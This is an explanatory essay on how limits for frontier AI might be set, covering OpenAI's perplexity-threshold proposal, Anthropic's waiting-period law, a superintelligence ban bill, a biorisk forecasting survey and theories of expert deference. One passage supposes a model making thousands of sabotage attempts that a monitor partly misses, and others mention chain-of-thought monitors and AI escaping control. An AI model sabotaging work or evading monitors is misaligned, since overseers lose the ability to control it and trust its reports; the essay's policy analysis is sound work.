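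The better a model predicts a text, the less space the text takes up when compressed using that model. A computer could store the text in about 1.5 bits per token with model A and 1.25 with model B. Pachocki therefore describes training as building a better compressor. He thinks most other techniques harness the intelligence that this process produces.

### What Pachocki proposed

OpenAI had kept its perplexity scores secret. Pachocki published them although they show competitors where the company stands. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* report these levels (the perplexities are worked out from the scores, assuming natural logarithms):

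| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4, which could reason usefully in steps |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | 2.0 | More transformative abilities, which OpenAI can't yet name |

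These small differences add up over a long text. A model at 0.76 gives a typical 100-token passage about ten billion times the probability that a model at 0.99 gives it.

Pachocki wants developers to commit to limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to exceed a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning steps that a model writes out before it answers or acts. The Free Press Journal reports that he wants there to be a series of limits eventually. He expects that AI could bring many rapid advances in training as soon as 2027, and doubts that monitoring will improve as fast.

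PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that the OpenAI chief scientist's proposal sets no first limit and no date. According to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), the proposal also does not define the milestone or say how to measure it or who would verify it. The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to it.

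The best argument for a general measure is that people can only test for dangers they have thought of. Pachocki admits that nobody could easily have foreseen which abilities would appear at which score, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. A perplexity limit could stop a developer before its models gained an ability that no evaluator had imagined. Perplexity also reflects gains in training efficiency, which a compute threshold misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes two members of METR who welcomed the publication. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, called perplexity a natural metric to build limits around.

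### What the score leaves out

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of his own measure, which Mint's *Explained* sets out at length. The most serious for a safety limit is that perplexity reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later training, for example to reason in steps before answering, can greatly increase what the model can do without lowering its perplexity.

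OpenAI's own figures show how much progress a perplexity limit could miss. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, even though GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. If developers had agreed in 2023 to a limit a little beyond GPT-4's score, it would have allowed almost all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. Pretraining has improved quickly since then, so a limit would restrict more today, but a company that reached it could still put its effort into the later stages of training.

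Comparing companies' scores is also difficult, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same document equally well, each giving it a total log probability of −760. If one company splits the document into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their models score 0.76 and 0.95 per token. A limit of 0.8 would stop the first company and allow the second to continue, though their models are equally good. Researchers can correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens.

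The choice of text is harder to correct for. OpenAI computes its scores on its own internal code, so they may be a poor guide to how well a model predicts a virology paper. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) tests models on 546 kinds of English text and code because a single score hides such differences. If companies shared one test text, a developer could train on it and get a misleadingly low score. Keeping the text secret would mean outsiders had to trust whoever held it. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's AI chief also thinks the companies' scores aren't directly comparable. Microsoft has a commercial reason to resist a measure designed by OpenAI, but the objection is correct for the current scores.

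Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that it can't show what an AI agent will do with access to other software, and would rather test agents in isolated environments. Such tests are closer to the harm, but they again require someone to think of the danger first. Another option is to forecast task performance directly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that a simple formula could predict results on several popular benchmarks from the training budget. Those benchmarks don't measure the ability to build a weapon or escape control, so it is unclear whether the method would work for a safety limit.

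Finally, nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the floor is above 0. If it is 0.6, a model that improves from 0.76 to 0.7 has closed 38 per cent of the remaining gap. If it is 0.3, the same improvement closes only 13 per cent. Equal improvements in the score may represent very different gains in intelligence. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to mean larger leaps as models approach the floor.

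Perplexity could still serve as an early warning despite these weaknesses. But the weaknesses make it a poor limit by itself, which may be why Pachocki wants other measurements too. If those measurements have to cover everything that happens after pretraining, they will need their own capability thresholds, with all the choices those involve.

### OpenAI's question for society

In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI proposed that there should be changing limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, commented that this was a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is right that nothing in the statement would stop a model today. But a company would find a numerical limit harder to ignore if it had publicly accepted it.

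OpenAI had already made a similar appeal to the public in 2023. Its *Governance of superintelligence* said that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, but that the company did not yet know how to design a process for this. If society has to set the limit but has no way to do so, developers will keep deciding in the meantime how capable their models become.

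### Questions that science can ask but not answer

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, named one source of this difficulty in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972). He used the term "trans-scientific" for questions that can be put to science but that science cannot answer. His best-known example is a factual question about very low doses of radiation. He asked whether 150 millirem raises the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent, as a straight-line estimate from higher doses implied. The experiment was not feasible because it would need about eight billion mice.

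Weinberg also called some questions of value trans-scientific, such as which kinds of research most deserve funding. He thought scientists had no special right to settle trans-scientific questions, which belonged to politics or to procedures in which opposing sides argue their case. In his view, scientists' particular duty was to make clear where science ended.

OpenAI's question about how far AI should exceed people is trans-scientific because it concerns values. What a model will be able to do at 0.7 is a factual question, and unlike the one in Weinberg's mouse experiment, it can be answered in practice by training the model. But a limit is supposed to delay that training. *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, an older internet forum discussion, contains the same complaint about an earlier score: nothing about the number indicated in advance that a model at one level would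 be useful and a model at a slightly worse one would be a toy.

So whoever sets the limit has to choose it before the most relevant evidence exists. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a dangerous ability will appear somewhere between 0.76 and 0.68, and that every point in that range is equally likely. The chance that the ability has appeared by the time a model reaches a score of *x* is

$$p = \frac{0.76 - x}{0.08}$$

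The cut-offs from the argument about inductive risk then give these limits:

| Missing the danger is | Stop when the chance reaches | Limit on log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| As bad as stopping unnecessarily | 50% | 0.72 |
| 9 times as bad | 10% | 0.752 |
| 99 times as bad | 1% | 0.759 |

The last limit is so close to 0.76 that an error of 0.001 in the score could matter. According to thezvi, OpenAI acknowledges that it had little text to test on. thezvi also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the published curve comes from how OpenAI measured it.

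### The attempt to separate assessment from management

In the late 1970s, US agencies fought a series of disputes over chemicals that might cause cancer. Industry groups wanted a central panel of scientists, separate from the agencies that wrote the rules, to assess the risks. Congress called for a study, which the National Research Council published in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*.

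The report distinguished risk assessment from risk management. In risk assessment, scientists estimate the risk from a substance by asking whether it can cause harm, how the harm varies with the dose and how much of it people encounter. In risk management, officials decide what to do about that risk, considering cost, law and politics. OpenAI's division looks much the same, with perplexity in place of the risk estimate.

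But the committee also found about 50 points in cancer risk assessment where the evidence allowed more than one reasonable choice. Assessors had to decide, for example, whether to count benign tumours along with malignant ones, and how to extrapolate from high doses to low ones. Both choices had large effects in the dioxin dispute. The committee called such choices risk assessment policy, to distinguish them from science and from the later decision about what to do. It therefore rejected the separate scientific panel and asked agencies to keep assessment distinct from that later decision in their reasoning. It also recommended written guidelines for the choices within assessment, so that assessors would not have to make them anew in each case.

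That recommendation would suit a perplexity limit well. Before anyone knows the next model's score, developers could agree on the test text, how to correct for differences in tokenization, and which other measurements to include. They could not later choose whichever version put their own model on the permitted side. The guidelines would still involve value judgments, but people could see and dispute those judgments before knowing which company would benefit.

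### Who draws the line

Weinberg and the 1983 committee both tried to say where the line between science and policy falls. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn asked what people gain by drawing it in a particular place. In a 1983 article, *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, he called efforts to draw such lines boundary-work. One of his cases, the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, presented science as practical and based on observation when he competed with the clergy for authority, but as theoretical and valuable for its own sake when he competed with engineers. Each description had some truth in it and helped scientists against the rival Tyndall was facing.

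Gieryn argued that boundary-work can extend scientists' authority, exclude competitors or protect scientists from outside control. It can also shift blame for the consequences of research onto the people who apply the research. OpenAI's division between metric and limit could have several of these effects. A developer's chief scientist is the natural person to choose perplexity if that choice counts as science. If the limit is society's responsibility, part of the blame for going too far falls on a public that has not yet had a chance to decide.

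This is a reason to ask why the line falls between the metric and the limit, and who else had a say in the metric. It does not show that OpenAI is insincere. Publishing the scores had downsides for the company, and Pachocki was open about their weaknesses. Boundary-work can serve a company's interests and still put the line in a sensible place.

In *Contested Boundaries in Policy-Relevant Science* (1987), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, studied how regulators handled such lines in American disputes over cancer risks. Scientists, officials and interest groups used terms such as "trans-science" and "risk assessment" to claim decisions for themselves. The labels could not settle these disputes because they were part of them: calling a question scientific gave scientists more control over it, while calling it policy left it to the agency.

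In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Jasanoff studied the scientific committees that advise the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration. The successful ones went beyond questions of fact and negotiated with officials over which questions were scientific and what evidence would be enough, but their authority still depended on the public seeing them as scientific. She described their best results as "serviceable truth", meaning knowledge that is scientifically acceptable, good enough to support a decision and fair to those exposed to the risk.

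By that standard, perplexity could be good enough without measuring intelligence perfectly, if independent researchers accepted it for this purpose and the people who would bear the risk had reason to think that nobody had chosen it for convenience. It meets neither condition yet, because a single company chose it and tested it on text that outsiders cannot inspect. Jasanoff's work also suggests that publishing more data will not be enough, because rivals who dislike the outcome can always find another uncertainty to contest. Companies and regulators would have to negotiate the measure as well as the limit.

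### What is measured and what is chosen

The 1983 report's method of looking for choices inside the assessment also works for the perplexity proposal:

| Part of the proposal | What researchers can measure | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy | How closely perplexity has tracked particular abilities in past models | Which abilities matter, and whether to restrict general intelligence or only dangerous uses |
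| The test text | A model's score on any given text | Whether code, biology or ordinary conversation should count most |
| The first limit | How scores have changed, and what appeared at each level | How much chance of an unknown danger to accept, and how much benefit to give up |
| The milestone | How often a monitor detects misbehaviour in a test | How much misbehaviour a monitor may miss |
| The verifier | Whether two laboratories get the same score for a model | Whom the public should trust, and what access and powers they should have |

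The milestone involves a value judgment, though it could easily pass for a purely technical matter. If a monitor catches 99 per cent of a model's attempts at sabotage and the model makes 10,000 attempts in a year, 100 will get through. An engineer can work to raise the detection rate, but can't discover by experiment whether 100 undetected attempts are tolerable. That depends on what the attempts could destroy and whose property or lives are at stake.

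The choice of proxy affects which risks a limit addresses. A perplexity limit treats general intelligence as the danger, so it would restrict a model meant for cancer research as much as one meant for hacking if both had the same score. People who mainly fear losing control of very intelligent AI may think this is right, while those who mainly fear bioterrorism would probably prefer to restrict only dangerous biology. Neither limit directly protects people from job losses or discrimination.

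The choice of proxy also affects which companies the limit restricts most. A developer that relies on larger pretrained models would reach the limit sooner than one that gets similar abilities from later training. If perplexity became the only legal measure, developers would have an incentive to shift towards later training, where the measure works worst.

The most important question may already be settled by the time society is asked to choose a number. For example, a citizen who wants to restrict autonomous AI agents regardless of their general intelligence cannot express that view by choosing between 0.72 and 0.75.

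### Analysis and deliberation in turn

In 1996, another committee of the National Research Council addressed this problem in *Understanding Risk*, a report edited by Paul Stern and Harvey Fineberg. The report criticised the habit of treating an account of a risk as a summary that scientists write for officials after the analysis. A technically excellent analysis can still answer a question that the people affected did not ask. The committee therefore wanted scientists to address the questions that matter to those people, which it called getting "the right science", as well as to analyse them correctly.

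It proposed alternating between analysis and deliberation instead. In analysis, experts use systematic methods to answer factual questions. In deliberation, officials, experts and the people affected discuss what matters to them and what the findings mean. They take part from the start, when the problem is defined, and their discussions determine what the experts study next.

For AI, the process might begin with a public body identifying the outcomes it most wants to avoid, such as an AI system that escapes control or a cyberattack on hospitals. Researchers would then check how well perplexity had tracked the relevant abilities in past models. They might report that perplexity hadn't reflected most of the gains from reasoning and suggest adding a test of agents. The public body could accept the second measure, ask for another or decide that a general limit was the wrong tool. It would discuss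 numbers only after that, and would revisit the measures as new evidence came in.

This is slower than OpenAI's division. If Pachocki is right about 2027, a long process might finish after the models it was meant to govern exist. The 1996 committee did not want an elaborate process for every decision. A temporary limit could apply during a fuller discussion, but somebody would have to set it, and if it was lenient, developers would have a reason to prolong the discussion. Methods of consulting the public also vary widely in quality.

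### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November, the same day as OpenAI's statement, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a larger role for government. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a limit on the pace of the frontier as a whole.

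Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the speed limit as a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. During that time, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work. Regulators could also block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. For the frontier as a whole, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute. A developer whose model passed one without matching improvements in safety could not train or deploy it. An agency would set these thresholds, and Amodei suggests no values for them.

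Anthropic has adopted a shorter waiting period of 14 days for its own models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that once AI begins to improve itself, it might take six more generations to reach an extremely dangerous level. Anthropic's waiting periods would then add at most 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 under the proposed law. The real delay would be smaller if people and older models kept working on the next generation during the waits.

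The right length depends partly on facts, such as how long evaluators need to examine a model, and partly on value judgments about how much certainty they should have before the next step and how many benefits people should wait for. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", a description too vague for an agency to apply. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that very small risks would require many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Much of their disagreement is about how hard the technical problems are, but two people who agreed on the difficulty could still differ over whether to accept a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for earlier cures.

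Under Amodei's plan, an agency with legal powers could stop a company that disagreed, which is a clear advantage over Pachocki's. But experts would still make the value judgments, because the agency's staff would have to decide which risks are unacceptable. thezvi asks who would audit the companies' risk assessments and who would decide whether they were good enough. Congress could answer part of this by writing an acceptable level of risk into the law. If it only told the agency to prevent unacceptable risks, officials would face the same choices companies make now, though they would at least answer to elected politicians.

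Anthropic's conduct is another reason for doubt. Common Dreams (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who agrees with many of the proposals but points to the company's lobbying. He says the only federal bill it had supported would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. This evidence bears on whether Anthropic will fight for such a law, not on whether the law would be good. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, object to the approach itself. They argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so an agency that judged models one by one might approve unsafe ones.

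### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a stricter proposal in September. According to Common Dreams, their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

| | Pachocki | Amodei | Sanders and Casar |
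|---|---|---|---|
| What the limit applies to | Perplexity and other measurements | Capability thresholds, and the use of new models to build their successors | AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities |
| When development may continue | When monitoring reaches a milestone | After 60 to 90 days or more, and when safety has kept up | After federal rules are in place, but never beyond the ban |
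| Who decides | Developers, by agreement | An agency, under a law | Congress |

Under the bill, AI should not exceed people at all, which is the most direct answer to OpenAI's question about how far it should. Elected representatives would make that value judgment openly, before choosing any metric, and voters could hold them accountable for it. The representatives would also be rejecting the benefits such AI might bring, even if researchers later found a way to make it safe. Amodei opposes a pause partly because of those benefits and partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland shares the concern about China but concludes that the United States should pause and use the time to seek an agreement.

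Under a ban, someone would still have to determine when AI has surpassed human abilities. Computers have long been better than people at arithmetic, and OpenAI's models already solve mathematical problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve. Yet the same models may fail at tasks that an ordinary office worker can do. Regulators would have to decide which abilities count, whether to compare AI with an average person or the best expert, and how many failures to overlook. They might even use perplexity as part of the test. Although Congress would have decided what to prevent, these technical choices would determine which models the ban covered.

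## A forecasting panel on biological risk: what deference to experts covers

Whoever sets a limit on AI, whether a company, an agency or Congress, will need specialists to estimate how dangerous a model is. Most people can't check such an estimate, so they have to defer to the experts, accepting their judgment without examining the grounds for it. How far they should defer depends on what the experts have been able to judge, and a large survey on biological risk is a good test case.

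### What the panel predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. The institute recruited the experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity. Over three-quarters of the experts had doctorates, and 59 per cent knew both biosecurity and laboratory work. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME.

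The main question was how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. Participants first answered it without assuming anything about AI, then under 13 assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026. One was that AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Participants also considered a world in which AI enabled 10 or 50 per cent of non-experts to make live influenza virus, with and without safeguards. The experts' median answers were as follows (the expected deaths, added here, count each epidemic as 100,000 deaths and so are minimums):

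| Assumption | Yearly risk | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 300 |
| AI matches the top team of virologists | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 400 |

Under the safeguards, companies would keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, and major economies would require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. The 0.4 per cent should be compared with the 1.25 per cent, although the press tends to compare it with the more striking 1.5 per cent.

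The 0.3 per cent is not the risk in a world without AI. It already includes whatever progress each participant expected. Let *q* be the probability a forecaster gives to AI matching the virologists by early 2026, and *r* the percentage risk if it does not. To be consistent, her answers must satisfy

$$0.3 = 1.5q + (1 - q)r$$

Since *r* can't be negative, *q* can't be more than 0.2. The medians can come from different people, so they need not fit the equation exactly. But anyone who gave both of these answers must have thought AI was unlikely to perform that well that soon.

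### How well the forecasters did

In April 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already matched a top team of virologists, which the median participant had not expected until after 2030. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute's summary of the study, adds that AI had probably also reached a second of the 13 capabilities, giving strong answers to long questions about making biological threats.

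The experts' current estimate may not be 1.5 per cent. A forecaster who imagines AI passing the test years early may also imagine that it is improving quickly at everything else, and part of her 1.5 per cent would come from that assumption. Once she learns that a model has passed, she may instead decide that the test was less demanding than she had thought. The only way to find out what the experts now think is to put the questions to them again, as the institute planned to do.

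A later survey by the institute found an error in the other direction. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices. These are the median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
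|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 7% | 5% |

The 30 biosecurity experts fell between the two groups. Virologists presumably know the most about laboratory work, yet their forecasts were furthest off, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard that work is for a beginner. But the groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant.

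Specialists underestimated how fast AI would improve on a written test and overestimated how much it would help a novice in the lab. These errors would bias an estimate of the risk in opposite directions, so it is hard to say whether the panel's figures are too high or too low.

The forecasters also disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. In the later survey, which asked about an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, the median was again 0.3 per cent. But a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter at 1 per cent or more, 200 times as high. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results of the trial, 26 lowered their estimates, nine raised them and the rest made no change, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent. The range also narrowed considerably, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers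 by then, so some of the new agreement may come from experts deferring to one another.

It would take a very long time to find out who is right. Anterola and colleagues point out that specialists in cyber risk can consult decades of records of breaches and software flaws, while the number of sophisticated modern biological attacks is effectively zero. Even ten years without such an epidemic would be weak evidence either way, because the chance of that is 97 per cent if the yearly risk is 0.3 per cent, and still 86 per cent if the yearly risk is 1.5 per cent.

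Forecasters seem to agree more when they have a record of past events to consult. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams compares the median forecasts from a 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks. For a catastrophe from a natural pathogen, superforecasters gave 1 per cent and biorisk experts gave 0.85 per cent. The two groups differed more on the other biological risks, for which superforecasters gave lower figures than the experts.

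### Three things to defer on

Someone who accepts the panel's figures has deferred to it on an estimate. A verdict that a model needs safeguards depends on two further judgments, and the panel made neither:

| What one might defer on | Example | What the panel offers |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate | How likely is a human-caused epidemic if AI can match top virologists? | A median of 1.5 per cent a year |
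| The standard of proof | How sure must a company be that its model has this ability before it adds safeguards? | Nothing |
| Whether the risk is worth taking | Do the benefits of such a model justify the risk that remains with safeguards? | Nothing |

Suppose a law requires safeguards for any model that raises the yearly risk by one percentage point, and 30 of 46 experts think a new model does. The count is useful, but it does not show whether 30 is enough to require the safeguards. A legislator who mainly fears missing a danger might require them if only ten experts agreed.

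By the panel's estimates, the safeguards would remove most of the added risk in the influenza scenario but leave the risk a tenth of a percentage point above its starting level, which amounts to at least 100 expected deaths a year. People who accept every number in the survey could still disagree about whether this is acceptable. Someone who expects AI to speed up vaccine research may think the benefits justify the remaining risk. Others hold that some risks are intolerable whatever the benefits, a view that Jackson and colleagues trace to the treaties that prohibit chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines.

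The safeguards have drawbacks too. If companies had to keep the weights of every frontier model private, independent researchers could no longer study or adapt the best models on their own computers. The panel estimated how much such measures would reduce the risk, but not whether they are worth having. TIME reports that the researchers went on to recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA. This is probably good advice, and few people would dispute the value judgment it requires, but a rule against open weights would require a much more contentious one.

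The estimate depends on how the institute combines the forecasts. Four invented forecasts of 0.005, 0.1, 0.5 and 5 per cent have a median of 0.3 per cent and a mean of 1.4 per cent. A median keeps one wild guess from dominating the result, while a mean gives weight to the possibility that the most alarmed forecaster is right. The institute reported medians, as is common in such surveys, and anyone who defers to its figure also defers to that choice.

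### Judging experts from the outside

Philosophers have suggested several ways for a layperson to tell which experts deserve deference. A useful test case is Anthropic's June 2026 judgment that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for helping well-resourced teams.

Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between rival experts: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. He thinks track records may be the most useful. A layperson can't follow the calculations behind an eclipse prediction, but she can see whether the eclipse happens. He also warns that agreement among many experts adds little evidence if they merely repeat one another.

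By Goldman's criteria, the Mythos 5 verdict deserves only moderate confidence. The evaluators were well qualified, and outsiders can read some of their reasoning. But Anthropic earns money from the model, few independent experts could repeat the tests, and nobody has a track record of judging whether a model can replace a leading specialist in a weapons programme. Forecasts of test scores are easier to check because, like predictions of an eclipse, they turn out right or wrong, in this case within a few years. Such checks showed that AI improved faster than the panel expected.

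Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that an ordinary person with internet access can judge whether scientists have the right expertise, are honest, respond responsibly to evidence and criticism, and have reached a consensus. Her main example is climate change, where thousands of specialists publish their data and check one another's work.

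A layperson has less information for judging whether to trust a threshold verdict. Anthropic does well on Anderson's responsibility criterion in one respect, since it published the rice exercise, the strongest evidence against its own conclusion. But a layperson can't look for an expert consensus when only a handful of people have tested the model without its safeguards. Anderson's criteria would be much easier to apply if several independent teams had the same access and published their verdicts separately.

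Goldman and Anderson mainly ask whether an expert is likely to be right and honest. An evaluator could pass all their tests and still treat a miss as less serious than the public does.

### When experts weigh errors differently

Suppose Anthropic's evaluators had put the chance that Mythos 5 was above CB-2 at 5 per cent, an invented figure. They consider a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, so their cut-off is 10 per cent and they report that the model has not crossed the threshold. A citizen who considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm has a cut-off of 1 per cent, so on the same estimate she would report that it has. Should she accept their verdict?

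Gürol Irzik and Faik Kurtulmus would say that the citizen can trust the evaluators only up to a point. In *What Is Epistemic Public Trust in Science?* (2019), they distinguish basic trust, which requires good reason to think that scientists are reliable and honest, from enhanced trust, which also requires good reason to think that the scientists weighed the risks of error as she would. This second requirement builds on Rudner's argument. The citizen can have basic trust in the evaluators and believe their 5 per cent figure, but she lacks grounds for enhanced trust, so she should not take "not crossed" as a reason to feel safe.

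This is a good diagnosis, but it gives the evaluators no way to earn everyone's full trust. Her neighbour may think the two errors are equally bad, and one verdict can't suit both people.

Torsten Wilholt answers that scientists should keep to shared conventions. In *Epistemic Trust in Science* (2013), he argues that conventions such as a standard significance level let people with different values rely on the same research, because everyone knows roughly what risk of error the community accepts. In an earlier paper, he described bias as breaking such a convention to get a preferred result. One of his examples is industry-funded research that tested bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that acts like oestrogen, on a strain of rats that hardly responds to oestrogen.

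If every developer used a cut-off of 10 per cent, the citizen could infer from "not crossed" that the probability was below 10 per cent, and compare that with her own, lower limit. At present she can't, because companies use different baselines and pass marks and sometimes revise their thresholds shortly before applying them. But a shared convention can still be a bad one. The 5 per cent significance level is about as well established as any, yet it made the novice trial likely to miss a doubling of the odds of success. Wilholt's argument is a reason for developers to share a cut-off, but not for choosing any particular one.

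In *Democratic Values* (2021), Andrew Schroeder argues that when scientists must make value judgments in reaching their main conclusions, they should normally use the values of the public or its representatives, even if they personally disagree. He allows for correcting values that are misinformed or unjust, such as racist ones. He also allows scientists to publish further analyses based on other values.

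Suppose 60 per cent of the public think a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 40 per cent think it is 99 times as bad. If the evaluators follow the majority, they will still report that Mythos 5 has not crossed the threshold. The citizen will still disagree, but she will have had a say and been outvoted. Schroeder's proposal works best within a single country, but an epidemic would cross borders, and most of the people at risk from an American company's model can't vote in the United States.

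A simpler remedy would be for the evaluators to disclose their values and let everyone adjust for them. In a 2018 paper subtitled *Against Transparency, Openness, Sincerity and Honesty*, Stephen John doubts that this would help. He argues that many people have a false picture of how science works, so when they see scientists making the ordinary judgments that research requires, they may mistake these for misconduct and stop trusting sound findings. He discusses the emails that hackers took from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia in 2009, which some readers wrongly saw as proof of fraud.

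A company that announced "we treated a missed pandemic as nine times as bad as an unnecessary restriction" might well get a similar reception. But John's argument applies much more to the general public than to a regulator or an outside auditor, who would understand why the number is needed. It also depends on the judgments behind the finding being sound. When a company judges its own product, secrecy could just as easily protect an unsound finding.

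In earlier work John suggested that scientists who address a varied public should assert only what meets a very high standard of proof, so that people can rely on it whatever their values. If the evaluators had to be 99 per cent sure before making either claim, they could not say whether Mythos 5 was above or below CB-2. Saying so would be more honest than reporting "not crossed", and the citizen would know that the question was open. Anthropic would still have had to decide which safeguards to use.

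The most workable arrangement probably combines Wilholt's and Schroeder's proposals. Evaluators would follow shared conventions for the many small choices in testing, and a public body would set the probability cut-off for a verdict.

### How experts and the public differ

None of this would matter much if experts and the public weighed risks alike. They seem not to feel alike about AI, at least in the United States. Pew Research Center (2025) compared a sample of American adults with AI experts, whom it recruited mainly from people who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them:

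| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Expect AI to harm them personally | 15% | 43% |

The groups do agree on some policies. Both want more personal control over AI and worry that there will be too little regulation, according to the report on this survey, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025).

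A newer survey suggests that the public is more concerned than experts even though it thinks disasters less likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, conducted in May and June 2026, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62 per cent for experts, 70 per cent for superforecasters and 35 per cent for the public. If concern depended only on the probability of a disaster, experts should be more worried than the public, though the comparison is rough because different people answered the two surveys.

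Some of the difference may come from other things people care about. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, found that about half expect AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively and form meaningful relationships. Neither harm appears in any developer's capability thresholds. Experts also expect to gain more from AI personally, which may make its risks easier for them to accept.

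These surveys give a good reason not to assume that AI experts can speak for everyone else on whether a risk is worth taking. They don't show that the experts are wrong, or that the public would choose stricter thresholds. People can be uneasy about chatbots in schools and have no opinion about virology. People who write AI papers also may not think like the biologists on the forecasting panel.

Above all, the surveys included no question comparing the two kinds of error. A more informative survey would give experts and the public the same facts, for example that there is a 5 per cent chance a model could help terrorists make a virus and that restricting it would delay a useful drug by six months. If the two groups still chose differently, the reason would be much more likely to be their values.

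### The case for deferring on everything

There is a serious argument for leaving the whole decision to experts, as people already do with aircraft safety. Hardly any airline passengers know what chance of a catastrophic failure US guidance accepts, and almost no one thinks they should vote on it. Evaluating an AI model is at least as complicated as certifying an aircraft. A layperson who doesn't know what a 5 per cent chance of crossing CB-2 involves can hardly say how to weigh the errors, and may base her answer on recent headlines.

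AI also advances faster than the public can make decisions. The forecasting panel's expectations about the virology test were out of date two months after the survey closed, and OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to decide whether an alarm during training is false. Finally, some of the evidence is dangerous to publish, because details of exactly where a model helps with a pathogen and where it fails would guide attackers. On this view, the public should choose trustworthy institutions and then let them work, as it does with intelligence agencies.

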